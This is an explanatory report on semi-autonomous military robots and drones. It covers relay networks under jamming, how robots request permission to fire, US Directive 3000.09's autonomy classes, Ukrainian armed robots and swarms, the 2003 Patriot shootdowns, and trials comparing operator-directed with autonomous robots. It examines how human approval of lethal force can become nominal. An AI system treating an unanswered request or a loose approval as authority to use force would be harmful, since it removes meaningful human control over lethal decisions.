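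DARPA (2019) reported that in a final demonstration in February 2019, six Tigershark aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones made four runs, again without communications or GPS. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the software was meant for.

The trials are good evidence that a group of aircraft can adapt its plan without live human direction. They are much weaker evidence of how reliably it would do so in combat, because the targets in the final demonstration were virtual and DARPA's announcements include no success or error rates. The commander had approved the objectives but could not judge a target that appeared after the link was lost.

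### FlyKites: robots as relays

When a robot loses contact with its operator, other robots in its team can restore the link. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes software for robots that explore caves or buildings where radios work only at close range. The robots spread out and meet in pairs at agreed times and places to exchange maps and requests for help. One of them returns to the operator with the latest information at a set interval, which was 60 seconds in the tests.

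When a robot needs help, the software finds the shortest path from it to the operator and chooses relay positions along it, each as far from the last as the signal allows. It assigns robots to these positions to complete the chain as quickly as possible, and any others keep exploring. Once the chain is complete, the operator has live video and can steer the robot that asked for help.

In a simulated cave measuring 65 by 57 metres, eight robots finished all five tasks that needed help, taking an average of 304 seconds from finding a task to completing it. The average was 894 seconds when the robots explored everything before dealing with requests, and 424 seconds when the operator walked to each robot without using a chain of robots. An operator who stayed at the entrance could help with only 60% of the tasks, because each radio reached five metres and eight robots in a line could span at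 most 40.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method with three real robots in an office. The operator walked part of the way to shorten the chain, then used the farthest robot to inspect one room and push open the door of another.

A five-minute response time is useful for a robot stuck in a cave, but the question at the plank bridge would have expired long before then. Difficult surroundings can also require many relays. In *Communication Network Construction Behaviors for Robotic Convoying* (Noren, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), robots dropped out of a convoy one by one to act as relays, and one simulated route through a city needed 29. Each relay is a stationary robot that an enemy can destroy. In this system, a robot that loses its link visits the stored relay positions, nearest first, and finally returns to base. When a relay failed in a trial with three real robots, one of the others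 went back to replace it and the third continued its mission. In a longer chain, one failure can force several robots to move.

### What autonomy replaces

Jamming gives armed forces a reason to let robots make decisions themselves, even when a person would make them better. A jammer can stop a teleoperated vehicle within seconds, but it cannot stop one that steers by its own cameras and a stored map, or an attack drone that can finish its flight without the pilot. The commander of the Lava regiment's ground-robot battalion said that one advantage of the unit's self-driving vehicle is that it depends less on Starlink. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's AI centre, considers the ability to work through heavy electronic interference crucial, although UNIAN reports that his goal is effectiveness rather than 100% autonomy.

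Much of the human judgement happens earlier, when somebody chooses the route, the limits and the defaults. That person may have more time to think than an operator under pressure, but cannot see what the robot will find. The planner who chose the ford as the default could not have known that a family would take shelter beside it that morning. An operator watching live video might notice the family without being asked, but a robot out of contact would need software that recognises them and a rule for what to do.

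## Requests to use force and who is in charge

If the supply robot's software recognised the family at the ford, the robot could at least stop or turn round. A robot with a machine gun may have to establish whether the people in front of it are a target, and designers usually leave that judgement to a person. The way the robot presents its request affects how much the person really decides.

### Asking what something is and asking to shoot it

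A robot can ask its operator for information, as in "Is this an intruder?", or for permission, as in "May I fire?" The operator answers the first question by judging what a picture shows, and the second by deciding what the robot should do. But if the robot already has orders to fire at intruders, a yes to the first question also authorizes it to fire. The robot in Fong's surveillance test combined the two questions when it asked whether someone was an intruder and said it would follow them if so, though following a visitor by mistake does little harm.

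Suppose an armed robot guards a depot under orders to fire on anyone carrying a weapon. It sends its operator a picture of a man with something long over his shoulder and asks whether he is armed. The operator thinks there is an 80% chance that the object is a rifle and a 20% chance that it is a spade, so the honest answer is yes. Under its orders, the robot would then fire, but permission to fire should require far more certainty. If killing a farmer is 19 times as bad as letting an armed enemy through, the expected loss is 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 from firing and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from holding fire. An operator who understood the question as a request to shoot should refuse unless at least 95% sure that the man is armed.

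Permission to use force also depends on facts that the label "armed" leaves out, such as whether the man is surrendering or has children behind him. The risk of missing these facts grows when two people share the work. For example, the robot asks an analyst whether a man is armed, the analyst answers yes, and the commander's screen then displays "armed intruder confirmed". The commander approves the shot because somebody seems to have been certain, while the analyst assumed that somebody else would decide whether to shoot.

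A designer can keep the questions separate by having the robot store the operator's answer about the rifle as data, along with how confident the operator is. The robot then asks for permission to use force in a separate request, with an up-to-date picture. US policy requires part of this. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) says the operator's display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform.

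### From detection to the last chance to stop

Suppose the man at the depot appears 300 metres away and walks towards the robot at two metres a second. The operator wants to settle the matter before the man is within 60 metres, which leaves 240 metres, or 120 seconds. The table shows one possible breakdown of that time, using assumed durations.

| Step | What the operator knows | Seconds used | Seconds left |
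|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: the software sends an alert and the operator turns to the screen | Something is moving on the track | 20 | 100 |
| Identification: the operator zooms in and checks a map of friendly positions | A man is carrying something long, and no friendly unit has reported being there | 45 | 55 |
| Approval: the robot asks permission and the operator consults a commander | He has a rifle and is still coming, but his intentions are unclear | 25 | 30 |
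| Firing: the operator approves and the gun fires | What the camera showed about half a second ago | 1 | 29 |
| Abort: the operator can stop the next burst | Whether the first burst hit, if the picture is clear | – | – |

The operator's best chance to stop the attack is before approving it, because they still have 30 seconds to look again or fire a warning shot. The man is 120 metres away at that point, and a rifle-calibre bullet covers that distance in about a fifth of a second, so an order to stop would arrive too late for the first burst.

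If the man rides a motorcycle at 15 metres a second, the whole sequence has to fit into 16 seconds, less time than the operator took to turn to the screen. Someone then has to watch continuously, detect him from further away, or decide beforehand what the robot may do.

An attack drone takes longer than a bullet to reach its target, but its crew can use that time to abort only while they can still communicate with the drone. *Ukranian Drones* reproduces a press account of a strike on a building in Borysivka in which the crew lost that ability. A pilot called Lipa pointed a Bumblebee drone's camera at the building. A crewmate, Bober, compared the picture with a digital map and agreed that it was the target. Lipa locked on and flipped a switch that handed control to the drone's software. The drone lost its signal on the way down but kept correcting its course and hit an outside wall. If someone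 had walked out with a white flag during the dive, the crew could not have called off the strike.

UNN's *Ukrainian marines delivered a ground-based robotic system to the left bank* (November 2026) describes an attack across the Dnipro in which Ukrainian marines kept the decision to strike open for longer. A drone carried over a small ground robot with a seven-kilogram warhead, and the robot drove itself along an assigned route to a building that Russian drone operators were using. The robot's operator, who could still have called off the attack in the final second, set off the warhead when a Russian soldier came out of the door.

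### What counts as semi-autonomous in US policy

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target. Selecting means identifying a particular target, or a particular group of targets, for attack.

| Class | What happens after activation | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | Not needed if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
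| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon can select and attack targets, but an operator can step in and end the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable | Needed, except for certain defensive and non-lethal uses |
| Autonomous | The weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator | Needed, except for certain non-lethal uses |

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. Where the Pentagon requires approval, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in urgent cases.

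A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones selected, choose the moment to fire and steer itself to the target. The Bumblebee was therefore semi-autonomous in this sense even after it lost contact, because its crew had picked the building. However, an order to attack any tank of a certain model does not make a weapon semi-autonomous, because a type of tank, unlike a particular formation of tanks, is not a specific group.

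The definitions overlap awkwardly. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets by itself, but semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to attack only targets an operator selects. A gun whose software could choose targets, but whose owners promise not to use it that way, might meet both definitions. The approval rules partly address this by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous.

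The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" is absent from the 2023 text, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that it does not appear in the original 2012 version either.

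President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in a memorandum of 5 June 2026. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that he wanted it to reflect AI's rapidly changing abilities. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 definitions are the latest available.

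### Three Ukrainian weapons

Ukraine's weapons show how the definitions in US policy work, even though Ukraine does not have to follow that policy. They also show how much the definitions depend on details that armies seldom publish.

#### The machine gun that held a crossroads

In late 2025 a Ukrainian ground robot with a heavy machine gun held a front-line position for about six weeks with no infantry there. Khomenko, in *Ukraine’s Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month*, identifies it as a Droid TW 12.7 and reports that its operator sent it out each morning to watch a crossroads and fire on Russian troops. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, cites the army's description of a 45-day mission with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. It is unclear from the two accounts whether the robot stayed out overnight, but according to both, a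 person controlled it remotely.

If that person aimed and fired the gun, the robot was at most semi-autonomous, and in ordinary terms it was a teleoperated gun. Its six weeks at the front are evidence of durable equipment and persistent crews, but provide little evidence about machine judgement.

#### The landing on Kinburn Spit

On 13 July 2026 Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade announced that an uncrewed boat had landed an armed robot on Kinburn Spit, a strip of land on the Black Sea. The brigade's video shows the robot firing at a target, but York (2026), in *'A new era of war begins'*, found no details of damage or casualties. Russian troops had been withdrawing in June, and Newdick (2026), in *Ukraine Lands Armed Robot Ashore In Russian-Held Territory Via Drone Boat*, could not establish whether any remained.

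War on the Rocks identifies the weapon as a Wolly 7.62, a machine-gun mount with AI-assisted targeting. According to eWeek's *Ukraine Deploys Machine Gun Robot From Sea Drone on Russian-Held Shore*, its manufacturer, DevDroid, says the AI helps operators find targets and that operators fire remotely. Ukrinform's *Mykolaiv Territorial Defense troops test Wolly remote fire control module* reported that the brigade's drone battalion had also tested a Wolly that a soldier could control through a cable.

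The robot was semi-autonomous by the manufacturer's description, because a semi-autonomous robot's software may point out a target as long as a person chooses to attack it. But Newdick thought the vehicle looked like one of the Rys family, made by another company, Roboneers, and wrote that such robots typically have AI that helps detect, track and engage targets. Viewers cannot tell from a video of a gun firing whether a person or the software picked the target.

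#### One scout and two bombers

Swarmer's software usually controls a swarm of one scout drone and two bomber drones. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, the operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers then attack it automatically. The swarm is semi-autonomous because the operator selects the target, even though the bombers decide when to release their bombs.

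Other accounts describe the operator's role differently. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), Swarmer's chief executive says the operator sets a search area and commands the drones to attack once they locate the target, which the scout identifies. An officer quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* likewise says the operator gives the drones a zone and the command to engage when they spot an enemy position. But *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* says the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video and can abort them, and Swarmer says humans approve strikes, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

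These versions may describe different missions, or the same procedure loosely. The operator could give the order "Attack once you find the target" before launch or after looking at the trench on a screen. The swarm is semi-autonomous if the operator has looked at the trench first. An order given before launch makes it autonomous, because "an enemy position in this area" does not identify a specific group. It is then also operator-supervised if the operator can stop the attack in time.

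### When approval is not control

An operator can meet the definition of control with very little effort. OODA Loop's *The robots are coming* (2024) describes a Ukrainian drone operator, Sherstyuk, who had said, "I will be in charge. But that only takes pushing three buttons." He marked targets on a map for a group of drones and pressed start. When the bombers had found the targets, he approved the attack, then took a phone call from his son while they carried it out.

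The phone call means that Sherstyuk was unlikely to notice a reason to abort. It does not prove that he approved carelessly, since he may have studied the targets beforehand. Whether he would have refused a bad target matters more than the number of buttons.

A record of approvals doesn't show whether an operator is judging each request. If an operator approves 198 of 200 requests, the software may be excellent, or the operator may approve almost anything. A unit could find out by planting wrong targets in its exercises. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of its requests and operators approve 18 of 20 planted errors. At that rate, 4.5% of requests would still lead to an attack on the wrong target, and the approval step would remove only a tenth of the errors.

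#### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members. According to the inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its equipment had lost power. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

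According to the inquiry, the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, given the ones Iraq was likely to have. The army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed.

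The crew checked the machine's classification but had almost no independent information to check it against. The lack of a transponder reply seemed to confirm the classification, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not have replied either. Overreliance on automation was part of the problem, but a more sceptical crew would still have had one minute to decide and the same information on the screen. Holding fire would also have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile.

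On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. US Central Command's investigation found that Patriot had wrongly identified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. An operator told that the software was 99.99% accurate would have no reason to expect so many false warnings.

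Under Directive 3000.09, a Patriot battery in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It would probably not need senior approval, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend manned bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment. The general rules on testing, training and clear displays would still apply, and they relate more closely to what went wrong in 2003.

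### Centaurs and minotaurs

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, argued in *Centaur Warfighting* (2016) against choosing between humans and automation. He used the centaur, half human and half horse, as a model for teams in which machines contribute speed and precision and people contribute judgement. In an attack, he wrote, the human may have three roles: operating the weapon, making the moral decision and acting as a fail-safe when the machine goes wrong. Automation can take over much of the first role and leave the other two to a person. Scharre accepted that this arrangement breaks down when events move too fast for people or when communications fail.

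Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke replied in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023) that future teams are more likely to have the machine in charge. The minotaur, with a bull's head on a human body, represents a machine directing people. Computers have advanced faster at analysis and planning than robots have at moving through buildings and handling objects, so an army that wants the best from both software and soldiers may let the software direct soldiers who do the physical work. If the software's orders kept more soldiers alive, commanders would also have a moral reason to follow them.

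Ukraine's experience fits the part of this argument about human bodies. Kirichenko writes that soldiers still have to clear and hold ground when Russian troops infiltrate a town, because robots cannot. On the machine's role, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, covers future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told the same reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine's wording concerns future systems and the official's concerns present ones, but the planned change is towards the arrangement Sparrow and Henschke expect.

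#### The operator as a resource

Collaborative control seems to support Sparrow and Henschke. Fong's group treated the operator as one more fallible source of information, and the only questions the robot would ask every novice were requests to walk over and help it. A person who labels pictures and frees stuck wheels whenever a machine asks looks much like the body of Sparrow and Henschke's minotaur, a human directed by a machine.

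Using someone's help is different from commanding them. A general depends on scouts and answers junior officers' questions without coming under their orders. Fong's operator chose the goal, could change it, and could leave a question unanswered. The robot asked for help to carry out the operator's plan. The operator is still in charge if they can refuse a request or call off the mission and the robot complies.

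This answer depends on the operator having the time and information to use that authority. The software determines which questions the operator sees and when. An operator who answers one every 20 seconds handles 180 an hour and has little time to consider whether the mission still makes sense. Sparrow and Henschke's description would fit that job fairly well, even though the operator formally commands the robots.

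What a robot does when its request goes unanswered matters most when the robot is armed. It should treat silence as a refusal. Otherwise, a jammer or a distracted operator could in effect authorise an attack. Directive 3000.09 requires this only in part. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from the operator, but an autonomous weapon that stays within those limits does not have to ask.

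## Semi-autonomy measured against remote control and full autonomy

Whether a robot should wait for a person's answer depends partly on how much that person improves the result. The most useful tests compare adjacent levels of autonomy, such as a person driving with collision protection and a robot driving with a person's hints. The evidence comparing remote control with full autonomy is therefore indirect, and much of it is about twenty years old.

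### Who should drive

*Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) described three experiments with the Idaho laboratory's small indoor robots. Two of the experiments compared a mode in which a person drives and the robot guards against collisions with one in which the robot drives and a person gives hints, here by briefly taking over with the joystick.

The laboratory tried both modes on 107 visitors to its science exhibition, aged 3 to 78 (average age 14). Without practice, each had one minute to find five objects, including two mannequins and a fake bomb, among office partitions. Visitors found more objects when the robot drove itself, but this may simply be because they had too much to do in a minute.

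The researchers therefore ran a longer test with 20 teams of six, mostly school pupils. Each team had to find three mannequins. Two members drove the robot, two followed it on a map and two operated the camera.

| Average result | Person drives, robot prevents collisions | Robot drives, person redirects it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found by one visitor in a minute | 2.35 | 2.87 |
| Time for a team to find three mannequins (seconds) | 641 | 467 |
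| Steering errors per team | 25.1 | 16.8 |

Teams finished 27% sooner when the robot drove, even though nobody was overloaded and the radio link worked. They also made fewer errors in total, mainly because they finished sooner. An error meant that the driver kept pushing the joystick in a direction the robot had blocked, and teams made about 2.3 of these a minute when they drove and 2.2 when the robot did.

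Some drivers refused to turn when their teammates told them to, saying it was better to let the robot choose the path. The teammates had a paper map that marked the mannequins, so trusting the robot may have slowed some teams down.

These results show that a robot could outdrive beginners indoors, but a soldier who steers robots every day might do better than the robot. Every driver had collision protection and every robot had some human help, so the experiments didn't measure plain teleoperation or full autonomy. Driving software has improved greatly since 2005, as suggested by the Lava vehicle, which drove itself over 93% of a supply route. Repeating the experiments on easy ground would probably favour the robot more.

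#### A map instead of video

In the remaining experiment, 64 museum visitors had three minutes to drive a robot through a maze and map as much of it as possible. All drove with collision protection. Half could watch live video, while the others saw a three-dimensional map that software built from the robot's laser readings.

Both groups explored about the same area. The group with the 3-D map moved the joystick 14% less and made 11.0 errors on average, compared with 14.3 for the group with video. Bruemmer and colleagues had noticed earlier that video could mislead drivers at doorways. The door frame disappears from the picture before the robot reaches it, so the driver sees the next room, assumes the robot is through, and cannot understand why it won't go forward.

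The video needed 3 million bits per second, about 47 times the 64,000 needed by the whole interface with the 3-D map. An operator could therefore steer over a link far too weak for video. However, a map built from laser distances would not help the supply robot's operator tell grass from wire. The researchers expected the best display to combine video with the map, because people often have to search for things by eye.

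### With and without an operator

The Subterranean Challenge missions come closest to a direct test of semi-autonomy against full autonomy. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) used the robots of an Australian team that tied for the top score in the September 2021 final but came second on a tie-break.

The comparison uses only 12 of the 16 missions. The other four were hour-long cave runs with an operator, who steered robots by hand for less than nine minutes across the four hours. This made the researchers wonder whether the robots needed an operator at all.

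They then ran six pairs of half-hour missions on a test site in Brisbane with ramps, tunnels, rough ground and dead ends. In each pair, an operator first directed the robots, then watched them explore the same course autonomously. The robot team usually had two tracked robots and one four-legged Spot, with a second Spot in one pair. Each course contained 16 objects.

| Result over six missions | With an operator | Without an operator |
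|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Total distance travelled (metres) | 9,455 | 8,324 |
| Ground covered (square metres) | 17,714 | 15,937 |
| Average time to first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time from detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

With an operator, the robots found 11% more objects, travelled 14% further and covered 11% more ground than without one. This was an advantage for semi-autonomy rather than remote control, because the operators steered very little. During the 70% of mission time spent in directed autonomy, they only assigned tasks or marked priority areas. The robots worked without direction for another 12%. Operators steered by joystick for an average of about two minutes per mission.

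Much of the operator's value came from small interventions. In one mission without an operator, a robot stopped after getting through a narrow gap because its software generated no new task on the other side. The operator who was watching thought a little steering or a couple of waypoints would have started it exploring again. Operators also sent robots to parts of the course that the software was leaving until late.

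#### When the human slowed the team

Operators took longer to deal with the robots' reports when they were also directing the robots. The two delays totaled 3 minutes 24 seconds when they were directing and 1 minute 39 seconds when they were not. One operator explained that anyone holding the joystick cannot do anything else. Operators also rated their mental effort and time pressure significantly higher in the missions they directed.

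The difference in delay probably exaggerates the human's effect. In the missions without direction, operators could only accept or reject a report, but in the others they could also correct its label or position, which takes time. Operators may also have recognised objects faster in the missions without direction, because they had seen the same course in the previous mission.

The operator's benefit varied with the course. In one pair of runs, the directed robots reached 15 objects eleven and a half minutes sooner than the robots working alone. In another pair, on easier ground, the undirected robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the directed ones. Intervention also caused damage in an earlier cave run, when operators who did not trust the software took over and the robots rolled over and damaged their equipment. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they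 would intervene less.

#### What the comparison leaves uncertain

In the missions without an operator, a person still had to confirm every find, so these missions were not fully autonomous. The robots' detectors raised so many false alarms that the team could not let the robots submit reports unchecked. In one of these missions, two objects did not count because they were classified after time ran out.

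Both operators were experts with about 100 runs each. A newly trained soldier might help the robots less, as the novices in Jiang's tunnel study did. The operator always directed the robots in the first mission of each pair, so the order could have affected the results. There were only six pairs of missions, and one blocked passage could account for several of the nine extra objects. The difference between two and three safety events is far too small to support a conclusion. People followed the robots, ready to stop them in an emergency, and the team had placed radio relays around the course beforehand, so the missions do not show what happens when a robot breaks down alone or loses its link.

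### How often vehicles need help off-road

Robots meet more varied obstacles in open country. According to NREC's *PerceptOR*, DARPA's PerceptOR programme tried to improve how ground vehicles perceive and cross such terrain, and one design used a small uncrewed helicopter to scout ahead. An independent group tested the vehicles on courses that the operators had not seen. *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish and colleagues, 2007) reported 296 runs covering 130 kilometres in 110 hours.

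Over the programme, emergency stops per kilometre fell by a factor of 22. The data sent to the vehicles per kilometre fell by a factor of 46, which suggests that operators gave far fewer commands. The vehicles still sent back about a third as much data as before, so operators may have kept watching closely. By the end, the most reliable system typically drove itself for 90% of the distance in desert, at about 2.4 kilometres an hour (66 centimetres a second).

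These are large improvements, but a ratio does not show how often a vehicle still needed rescuing. A 22-fold reduction could mean a fall from 22 stops per kilometre to one, or from 2.2 to 0.1, and the difference would matter a great deal to a supply unit.

*An Evaluation of Operator Workload, During Partially-Autonomous Vehicle Operations* (Schipani) covers 646 missions from the US Army's trials of its Experimental Unmanned Vehicle (XUV) in the early 2000s. The 1.6-tonne vehicle drove itself between preset points and could ask for help, for instance after backing up three times without finding a way past an obstacle. The operator could intervene only under about 15 defined conditions.

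The table's last column estimates the share of missions that would have needed no help. If interventions occur at random, with an average of *x* per mission, the share of missions with none is e<sup>−*x*</sup>.

| Ground | Missions | Interventions | Average per mission | Missions completed | Estimated share needing no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and dry | 177 | 48 | 0.27 | 97% | 76% |
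| Wooded | 181 | 177 | 0.98 | 86% | 38% |
| Urban | 288 | 106 | 0.37 | 92% | 69% |

The estimates are probably too low, because several interventions often occur in one bad mission, and some vehicles might have freed themselves eventually. Even so, the gap between the last two columns suggests that a supervisor mattered most in the woods. Missions outside the urban site were 500, 1,000 or 2,000 metres long. If each length was equally common, the vehicle needed help about every four kilometres on dry ground and every 1.2 kilometres in the woods.

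Planners had also misjudged the terrain. In the wooded trials, operators intervened 110 times on the course that planners had rated easier and 67 times on the one they had rated harder, because rain and snow had made the first course slippery. A robot that relied entirely on the planners' assessment would have started with wrong information about the terrain.

Operators rated their workload at 1.97 out of 10 when they only supervised and 6.55 when they had to intervene. The comparison doesn't separate the effort of steering from the difficulty of the spots where steering was needed. The two operators had no other duties, and Schipani expected operators to have less spare capacity when they had to watch several robots or search for targets.

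#### What changed after PerceptOR

DARPA started a newer off-road programme, RACER, in 2021. It aimed to let ground vehicles drive themselves fast enough to keep up with crewed ones, according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications. In March 2023, teams completed more than 55 driverless runs of roughly six to 18 kilometres each, as Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Conducts Third Test of Off-Road Unmanned Vehicle* and Joint Forces News (2023) reported. The runs totalled well over 300 kilometres in about two weeks, more than twice the distance of all the PerceptOR evaluation runs combined.

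A safety operator followed in a chase vehicle. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* describes later experiments with the Army and Marine Corps. In one, a demonstration at Fort Hood in October 2025, army engineers used a heavy RACER vehicle to practise breaching obstacles. The old intervention rates are therefore a poor guide to how today's vehicles would perform, but they are still evidence that the need for help depends heavily on terrain.

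### Landing by hand and landing automatically

Accident records measure drone losses better than short trials do, because they cover many thousands of flight hours. The US Army's Hunter drone was landed manually by a pilot who stood beside the runway with a controller like a hobbyist's and had to reverse left and right whenever the aircraft flew towards them. The Army's smaller Shadow drone took off from a launcher and landed automatically.

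*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) linked 15 of 32 Hunter accidents (47%) to human factors, compared with five of 24 Shadow accidents (21%). About seven of the 15 happened during landing and three during take-off. Without those ten, human factors would account for five of the remaining 22 Hunter accidents (23%), almost the same share as for the Shadow. This fits the idea that automation mainly removed pilot errors during take-off and landing.

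This comparison does not prove that the Shadow was safer. The figures are shares of accidents, and the flying hours needed to calculate an accident rate are missing. The aircraft also differ greatly, since a Hunter weighs nearly five times as much as a Shadow. Some of the records were one-sentence summaries that Williams had to classify partly by judgement. Failures of the automatic landing system also caused accidents.

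Automatic landing would have prevented at most a small share of the Air Force's Predator losses. In 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing acquisition chief, blamed the high losses partly on the Air Force's decision not to install automatic landing, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. According to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009), the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in serious accidents. Human error accounted for 36% of these losses, but only 15% of the accidents happened during landing, so preventing every landing accident would have saved about ten aircraft.

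The exact figures may be unreliable, because news reports of Young's remarks differed and staff later issued corrections (The Register, 2009). An Air Force commander pointed out that a Predator returning with little fuel was very light and hard to land in the strong crosswinds at Kandahar, where pilots could not choose another runway.

Later records confirm that drones that land automatically can still crash in many other ways. The Army's Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator that lands itself, had 12 mishaps in about 77,400 flying hours in 2017, or one every 6,450 hours. C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) looked at 35 of the Gray Eagle's most serious accidents. At least 11 apparently involved engine trouble and seven a lost link. Three aircraft flew into mountains, and two ran out of fuel while circling.

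People can still make mistakes elsewhere in an automated flight. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes 40% of Shadow mishaps in the 2019–2021 fiscal years to human error, up from 17% in the previous three years. Crews were flying fewer hours by then, so lack of practice may be part of the reason. Human error's share can also rise because other causes become rarer. FlightGlobal reported that mechanical faults caused 12 of 15 serious Predator crashes in 1997–2003, while human factors caused 12 of 15 in 2004–2006. But the Predator's overall accident rate had fallen.

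### The case for full autonomy

Jamming is the strongest reason to let a robot finish its work alone. The seven Gray Eagle accidents with lost links show that losing contact can lead to the loss of an aircraft even when much of the flying is automatic. None of the ground trials above deliberately cut the link and compared the results. DARPA did cut it in its CODE trials, but its announcements gave no success rates.

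Jamming is a reason to build robots that can work alone, but a weaker reason to remove the operator while the link works, especially since supervising a robot takes much less data than steering it.

Software can react in a fraction of a second, while Robinson's operators took minutes to process a report. The difference matters greatly against an incoming missile but hardly at all for a parked supply robot. In the search missions, the human helped the robots find their first object sooner but delayed the confirmation of finds, so the data do not support a general claim that people either slow robots down or speed them up.

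The argument from scale and staffing is that a force with thousands of robots cannot find enough supervisors, because one person can supervise only a limited number of robots. In Robinson's results, robots working without an operator found about 4.3 objects each per mission, and having an operator direct them added 1.5 objects per mission for the whole team. By this rough estimate, an operator was worth about a third of an extra robot. If robots are cheap and operators scarce, an army might do better to buy more robots and accept more failures.

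The estimate assumes that another robot would add as much as the existing ones, which the operators doubted on a course of that size. It also counts only objects found. If each robot carried a wounded soldier, a commander would not accept losing one passenger in exchange for more deliveries.

None of the trials above showed a saving in staff. The Idaho teams had six people for one robot. The XUV's operator rode in a vehicle with a driver and an observer, while another vehicle followed the robot to stop it if necessary. Each of Robinson's robots had a safety observer, whether or not an operator was directing it. These people kept the experiments safe, and an army might not need them in service, but because the trials used them, the argument that semi-autonomy saves staff depends on projections.

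### The case for keeping a supervisor

There is better data on unfamiliar situations and recovery. Robots needed help far more often in wet woods than on dry open ground, and one of Robinson's robots stopped making progress when it needed only a few seconds of steering. In such cases, a little work by the operator may save the mission. Schipani notes that without a person to intervene, a vehicle that gets stuck will most likely fail its mission.

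Better software may remove these failures one by one, as a defender of full autonomy could argue, and judging by RACER it has already removed many. But a supervisor is useful against failures that the engineers did not foresee, and short tests on prepared courses may include few of those. The results also don't justify constant intervention, since an operator can roll over a robot or crash a drone that would have managed alone.

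Somebody must be accountable for the harm a robot does, regardless of who finds more objects. If a robot delivers supplies successfully 99 times and drives into a family on the hundredth, somebody has to answer for the decision to send it and for the limits on what it could do. Military law can place that duty on a commander even when nobody supervises the robot. A supervisor may be able to prevent the harm, given enough time, the right information and a working link to the robot. None of these trials tested whether supervisors prevent such harm, because their robots were looking for ropes and mannequins, crossing empty ground or landing on runways.
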